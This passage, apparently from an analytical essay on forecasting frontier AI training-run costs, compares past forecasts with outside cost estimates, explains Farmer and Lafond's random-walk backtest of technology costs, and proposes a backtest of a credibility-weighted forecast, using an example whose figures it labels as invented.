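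The Forecasting Research Institute published scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* for the 38 of its 172 short-term questions that had known answers by then. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The median forecast was considerably more accurate but still didn't beat the trend rule. The summary gives no score for the cost question. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, so they underestimated AI there too.

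The results only modestly support extrapolation, because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Extrapolation can fail for training costs. In January 2023, the most expensive run in Epoch AI's data was Google's Minerva, at an estimated $3.27 million. Extending that cost at the study's growth rate of 0.49 orders of magnitude a year gives about $97 million for July 2025, a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. The growth rate was reasonable, so the forecast was too low because the starting cost was too low.

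The study's own best guess for 2025 was $380 million, with a 90% interval of $55 million to $1.5 billion. The adjustments behind that figure relied partly on intuition. It was within 30% of the Grok 4 estimate, the closest of all these forecasts. However, one success is little evidence that intuition is reliable, and Epoch AI produced both the forecast and the estimate it is judged against here.

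### Forecasts for 2026 and 2027

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the boldest forecasts. According to Cottier and colleagues, he said in 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year and up to $10 billion within two years. The estimated cost range for GPT-4.5 allows for a $1 billion run in 2024, although its midpoint is well below that. No published estimate is close to $10 billion.

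The definition of cost could explain much of the gap. Cottier and colleagues read the $1 billion as an amortized cost. If Amodei instead meant the price of the cluster, the comparable figure for Grok 4's hardware would be about $10 billion, assuming that its purchase cost was twenty times its amortized cost, as it was for GPT-4. The larger number was also given as "up to", which makes it a ceiling rather than a central forecast.

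Cottier and colleagues forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027, which is a few weeks away. The trend line behind that forecast gives about $310 million for July 2025, and Grok 4 cost 1.6 times that much.

Grok 4 is still the largest run with a published estimate, perhaps only because developers now disclose less. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), an audit of the evidence behind AI forecasts, found no training-compute figure for 19 of 27 closed models, including every closed model from 2026 in its sample. A developer may therefore already have completed a $1 billion run that no one outside the company can confirm.

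| Forecaster | Made | Quantity | Forecast | Outcome (outside estimates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2020 | Most expensive run by 2025 | $1 billion | $490 million |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | Largest experiment by end of 2024 | $35 million | $130 million to $1.2 billion |
| Tournament experts | 2022 | Largest experiment by end of 2024 | $60 million | $130 million to $1.2 billion |
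| Epoch AI | January 2023 | Most expensive run in 2025 | $380 million | $490 million |
| Amodei | 2024 | One run in 2024 | Close to $1 billion | $130 million to $1.2 billion |
| Amodei | 2024 | One run within two years | Up to $10 billion | $490 million is the highest published |
| Cottier and colleagues | 2024 | Most expensive announced model by start of 2027 | About $1 billion | Not yet due; $490 million is the highest published |

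All seven forecasts test whether people can predict the cost of the most expensive run in the industry. They provide no evidence on whether a particular developer's record improves a forecast of its next run. There are also too few of them to show how quickly errors grow as forecasts look further ahead.

### Farmer and Lafond's test on 53 technologies

Other technologies have longer cost histories. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 products, including transistors, solar panels and milk, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They then ran a *backtest*, which they call hindcasting. For each past year, they forecast later costs using only data up to that year, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Using six years of data for each forecast, they made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

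Their model is a *random walk with drift*:

log cost next year = log cost this year + drift + noise

In a random walk with drift, a product's cost changes each year by an average amount, the drift, plus a random shock. Shocks accumulate, so a product that becomes unexpectedly cheap this year starts next year from the lower cost. A forecaster using a fitted trend line instead expects the cost to return to the line. The random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

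Suppose the forecaster looks h years ahead and estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes. Each future year adds one shock, which contributes one unit of variance, so h years contribute h units. The estimated drift also has an error with a variance of 1 ÷ m, and multiplying the drift by h years multiplies that variance by h². The expected squared error is therefore:

noise variance × (h + h² ÷ m)

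For a forecast two years ahead, the part in brackets is 2 + 4 ÷ 4 = 3.0 with four past changes and 2 + 4 ÷ 10 = 2.4 with ten. The longer record reduces the typical error by only about 11 percent, because most of the error comes from future shocks.

A short record worsens the forecaster's estimate of the noise even more. When the noise is estimated from the same m changes, the expected squared error, measured against that estimate, rises by a further factor of (m − 1) ÷ (m − 3). The error rises from 3.0 to 9.0 with four changes, but only from 2.4 to 3.1 with ten. A developer with three runs has two changes, and the formula requires more than three changes. The forecaster therefore can't get a usable measure of the noise from that developer's record and has to use one from other developers, as the credibility formula does with σ.

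Farmer and Lafond had a milder version of this problem, since many of their histories had only 15 or 20 points. They estimated each technology's drift and noise separately, then divided each forecast error by that technology's estimated noise so that they could pool errors from technologies as different as milk and transistors in one test. They used one value for all technologies for autocorrelation, the tendency of one year's unusual change to carry over into the next, because no single history was long enough to measure it.

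The pooled errors grew with the forecast horizon h much as the formula predicts, but only after Farmer and Lafond allowed for autocorrelation. Without it, the predicted squared errors were about half the actual ones, so intervals would have needed to be 1.4 times as wide. They set the autocorrelation parameter to 0.63 because that value best matched the forecast errors, although a weighted average of the separate estimates was only 0.25. They acknowledge that the model may be wrong in detail.

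Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of heavy tails in their forecast errors, whereas Flyvbjerg and colleagues found them in IT projects. Farmer and Lafond's errors also kept falling as the record grew from four changes to 16, so discarding old data would have made their forecasts worse.

That second result may not carry over to AI developers. The unit cost of solar panels falls through many small improvements by many firms, whereas executives at a single company choose how much computing a training run uses. They can halve it between one model and the next, and OpenAI probably cut it for GPT-5.

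A developer's plans can also show a change in growth before its past runs do. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, converted OpenAI's spending projections into amounts of computing. The projected amount continues the company's past growth until about 2028, then grows more slowly. A forecaster who used only past runs would miss that slowdown, although OpenAI may revise its plans.

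The test is also somewhat easier than real forecasting because Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 products that showed no clear improvement over their full histories, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster working at the time would not have known which products to drop.

### A backtest for credibility weighting

The same approach could test the credibility formula. The forecaster picks a developer, hides its latest run and discards everything that became public after that run began, including other developers' later runs. Next comes a new reference trend, fitted without the developer's runs, and new estimates of σ and τ from the other developers. Four forecasts then compete:

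- The *prior alone* puts the hidden run on the reference trend.
- The *last run scaled by the trend* takes the developer's previous cost and multiplies it by the trend's growth since then.
- The *developer's own trend* extends the growth between its past runs.
- The *weighted forecast* uses the credibility formula.

Any of these methods could plausibly be the best. Scaling the last run is best if a developer's deviations accumulate, as shocks do in Farmer and Lafond's model. The prior is best if developers hardly differ. The developer's own trend is best if growth rates differ widely between developers and each developer's runs stay close to its trend.

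The score for each forecast is its logarithmic error, log₁₀(forecast ÷ actual cost), which is positive when the forecast is too high. If errors were measured in dollars, the most expensive run would dominate the comparison. The forecaster should also count how many 90% intervals contain the true cost and record how wide the intervals are, since wide enough intervals would always contain it.

For example, we can hold out the hypothetical developer's third run and forecast its cost from the first two, which cost $36 million and $347 million. The third run cost $417 million, when the trend was $208 million. With σ at 0.3 and τ at 0.25, two runs give a Z of 0.58.

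| Method | Forecast | Log error | 90% interval, either way | Contains $417 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior alone | $208 million | −0.30 | 4.4-fold | Yes |
| Last run scaled by the trend | $833 million | 0.30 | 5.0-fold | Yes |
| Developer's own trend | $3.3 billion | 0.90 | 16-fold | Yes |
| Weighted forecast | $310 million | −0.13 | 3.6-fold | Yes |

The weighted forecast is the most accurate, but these numbers are invented, and the third run's deviation from trend happened to fall halfway between those of the first two. The intervals are more instructive because they show that coverage alone would not have separated a good method from a very poor one. All four contain the true cost, even the one centred on $3.3 billion.

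### The missing data

A real test of these forecasts needs at least five or six developers with three or more flagship runs each, all costed under one definition. The published figures in earlier sections fall well short of that. Only OpenAI and Meta have two runs with dollar costs, and even those costs are based on assumed prices or wide ranges.

Those two developers' runs allow a small test of one method, scaling a developer's last run by the trend. Starting from the earlier figures for OPT-175B and GPT-4, the error is −0.55 for Meta's Llama 3 405B and 0.08 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The growth rate comes from runs up to the end of 2023, so neither of the runs being forecast influenced it. If GPT-5's computing cost as much per FLOP as GPT-4.5's, the forecast for GPT-5 is too high by at least 0.2, because the method adds six months of growth but GPT-5's run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. Three errors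 of such different sizes don't support any conclusion about the method.

A fuller test would naturally start with the code and data that Cottier and colleagues have published. However, the frontier runs in that data end in 2023, and Google trained many of them, which leaves few for each of the other developers. Extending the data to the present would require the training-compute figures that Costa found missing, and they are missing for the runs that a backtest would withhold and try to forecast.

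A backtest should also use the cost estimates that were available at the time of each forecast. Anthropic's disclosure led a commenter to cut an estimate for the company's models by three quarters, which changed the record of past costs as well as current ones. Using the revised figures would give the forecaster information that wasn't available before December 2026.

### What five or six developers can prove

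Even with perfect data, a test on six developers would only weakly distinguish the forecasting methods. If the credibility model is exactly right, with σ at 0.3 and τ at 0.25, and each developer has three past runs and one hidden run, the weighted forecast is the best possible, but its advantage is small. The table gives each method's typical (root-mean-square) error and the chance that it would beat the weighted forecast on total squared error across the six developers.

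| Method | Typical log error | As a factor | Chance of beating the weighted forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior alone | 0.39 | 2.5 | 24% |
| Last run scaled by the trend | 0.42 | 2.7 | 18% |
| Developer's own trend | 0.56 | 3.6 | 7% |
| Weighted forecast | 0.33 | 2.1 | – |

The prior alone, which ignores the developer's record, would win about one test in four. The test would need about 50 developers for the expected gap between the prior and the weighted forecast to reach two standard errors. Efron and Morris had only 18 baseball players, but the players' records were much noisier than developers' records, relative to the real differences within each group, so shrinkage could remove far more error.

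Hiding each run in turn and forecasting its cost would produce more scores from the same companies. This would help a little, but a developer that outspends the trend once will often do so again, so its scores aren't independent.

Interval coverage is just as hard to judge from six hidden costs. Correct 90% intervals would have only a 53% chance of containing all six. Intervals that were much too narrow, with a true coverage of 70%, would still have a 42% chance of containing at least five.

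If outside estimates of the hidden costs are each wrong by a typical factor of two, independently of the others, the number of developers needed rises from about 50 to about 85. Errors shared by all of one developer's estimates are a bigger problem because they bias the test. If outsiders estimate every Anthropic run at twice its true cost, its past runs will appear to predict its hidden run well because all the estimates contain the same error. Methods that rely on the developer's record would then score better in the backtest than they should, even if Anthropic's true costs had always followed the trend.
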